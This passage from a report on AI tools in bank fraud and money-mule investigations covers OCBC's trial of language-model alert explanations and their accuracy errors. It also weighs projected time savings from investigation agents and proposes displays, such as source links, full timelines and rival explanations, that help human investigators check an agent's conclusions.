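- agent, with two cases sent to a person: 41 of 60
- agent, with all eight disagreements sent to a person: 45 of 60

Even with a perfect reviewer, Sharma's rule does worse than leaving out the agent. Sending every disagreement to the reviewer does a little better. But the agent and the classifier agreed on 15 wrong answers, and a rule based on disagreement can't flag those.

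The agent and the classifier probably shared so many errors because they used the same evidence. As Sharma points out, everything the agent could look up came from the same data and model as the classifier's score, so its agreement was weak confirmation. A newer model might weigh that evidence better, but it would still have no other evidence. An agent that could check a company register or read an invoice would have new evidence, and its disagreements would be more informative. The numbers are tentative because Sharma used simulated data, made half the cases fraudulent, and devised the rule after seeing the results on the same 60 cases.

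### A month of written explanations at a bank in Singapore

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, kept people in charge of every alert and used a language model only to explain why software had raised it. Three full-time analysts worked with this system for a month, looking for money mules. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes how it works:

1. A classifier scores each customer using 280 features, such as how recent activity compares with the past six months.
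2. SHAP, one of the explanation methods in the retailer experiments, picks out the ten features that most influenced the score.
3. A language model turns those ten features into a short list of red flags in plain English.
4. An analyst reads the explanation, investigates, and decides whether the customer is a mule.

The old system was a set of five rule-based reports. Analysts confirmed 61% of its alerts, compared with 89% of the new system's:

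- old system: 61% of 211 monthly alerts ≈ 129 confirmed, 82 not
- new system: 89% of 302 monthly alerts ≈ 269 confirmed, 33 not

Confirmed cases roughly doubled, and false alerts fell by more than half. The totals are approximate, since the OCBC team also describes analysts reviewing 100 cases a week for four weeks, or 400 in total, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the classifier picks much better cases than the old rules did.

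The comparison can't show whether the written explanations helped, because they were introduced together with the new classifier. The team also did not assign alerts to the two systems at random, and the trial lasted only a month. In addition, the analysts who confirmed the alerts had read the explanations first. Suppose only 240 of the 302 customers were mules, and the explanations persuaded analysts to confirm 29 of the 62 innocent customers. The bank would still record 269 confirmed cases and a rate of 89%. To rule this out, the bank could hide the explanation for a random half of the alerts and have other analysts recheck a sample of both halves.

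The analysts found the explanations much easier to use than the bar charts in an earlier version, and said the text identified warning signs they didn't usually monitor. The explanations also led them to watch some accounts for a few weeks before much money had moved.

The explanations were not always accurate. Evaluators rated three language models on 20 alerts without knowing which model had written each explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, the model OCBC chose, got 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. Typical errors across the three models included misreading the ratio of money in to money out and overstating how much a feature had influenced the score, occasionally by a factor of ten.

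All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test included no innocent customers. A good explanation is most dangerous when the customer is innocent, because it can make a mistaken score sound reasonable. OCBC may add to that danger by prompting the model for suspicious patterns and red flags that explain the score, but not for reasons to doubt the alert, even though some of the ten features may lower the customer's risk.

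In one published example, a model may have misread a customer's age as evidence of fraud. The generated explanation read "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and included the suggestion that someone might be exploiting established accounts. The classifier's most influential feature is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the customer may have been 32 years old. The analyst did confirm the customer as a mule, based on whatever other evidence was available. A link from "32 years" to the original data field would have immediately shown what the figure measured.

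The age feature also raises a profiling concern. The classifier tends to give older customers higher scores, which the OCBC team thinks may reflect their vulnerability to recruitment by criminals. The team excluded gender and ethnicity and accepts that age and geography need regular review.

### From gathering evidence to checking an account

Analysts spend 40% to 60% of their investigation time gathering evidence, according to an industry estimate that FIS cites, so software that does this well would help them greatly. Bretton AI reports that senior investigators at Meso, one of its clients, found cases easier because the AI had already assembled the sources and observations.

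But some of the promised savings go further than that. Amalgamated Bank projects that FIS's agent will cut the time for a first review by more than 90%. Take an alert that used to need ten minutes, and assume that gathering took the largest share in that estimate:

- gathering evidence: 6 minutes
- judging it: 4 minutes
- total after a 90% cut: 1 minute

Even if gathering information now takes no time, the analyst has one minute for the judgement that used to take four. For deeper investigations, the bank projects a cut of about 98%, from five hours to six minutes. These are projections, and a well-organised file does make judgement quicker, but a bank that bases its staffing levels on them may leave analysts without enough time to question the agent's findings.

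Investigators also learn things they weren't looking for when they gather evidence themselves. For example, someone scrolling through two years of payments to find a transfer may notice that the customer runs a football club. They could miss this if they started from an agent's finished account, which includes only the information the agent selected.

In the earlier example, a customer organised a football team's trip. An AI agent might report that the customer was probably a money mule because they received £400 from each of 15 people and sent the whole £6,000 to one company the same afternoon. The conclusion is wrong even though those facts are true. Different displays would help an investigator discover the mistake.

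Source links let the investigator confirm each payment with a click. They are good at exposing invented or exaggerated facts, such as OCBC's tenfold errors, if each link opens the exact record rather than a folder of 40 documents. In the football case, the investigator would be able to confirm every payment, which might make them trust the conclusion more.

A timeline would work better, as long as it shows the customer's whole history and marks the payments the agent chose. Suppose the same 15 people have each paid the customer £20 a month for two years. If the timeline covers only the past week, they look like strangers sending money to a mule. Showing the earlier monthly payments as well makes the £400 payments look like something a club might collect.

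The investigator should also be able to see which records the agent opened but didn't mention, and which it never opened. Software can record the first kind, as in Fu and colleagues' logs. An investigator can't read 200 unused records in five minutes, so the screen could start with those that count against the agent's conclusion. In this case, that might be the travel agent's entry in the company register. At OCBC, it could be the features that lowered the customer's score, which the bank's software already calculates.

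Finally, the display could show a rival explanation beside the agent's. "Money mule" and "group booking" both fit 15 payments in and one payment out, but only a group booking explains two years of small monthly payments. The investigator could check by asking for the travel agent's invoice. If the agent writes both explanations, it may produce a weak innocent one that is easy to reject. Asking investigators to write their own explanation before they see the agent's conclusion would avoid this, but it would take longer.

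Researchers have tested parts of this, but mostly for other purposes:

| Display | Error it could reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Written account alone | Few, unless the text contradicts itself | Three OCBC analysts found it helpful, but the trial didn't isolate its effect on their decisions |
| Source links | A false or exaggerated fact | Projected time savings for FIS's agent |
| Full timeline | Missing context | Small studies of EVA, NEVA and DigitalTraces, in which investigators explored cases but didn't check an AI's account |
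| List of unused records | An omitted fact | Fu and colleagues measured what agents leave out, without human reviewers |
| Rival explanation | A wrong conclusion from correct facts | People relied less on wrong AI suggestions in research outside fraud work |

As the retailer experiments showed, investigators' opinions of these displays won't be enough to choose between them. In a better experiment, researchers would give investigators finished accounts, some of them wrong, and vary at random which displays they can use. They would then count how many errors the investigators caught and how many correct accounts they rejected. Bretton already has suitable material in the failed attempts from its benchmark, which include wrong decisions and correct decisions with faulty records.
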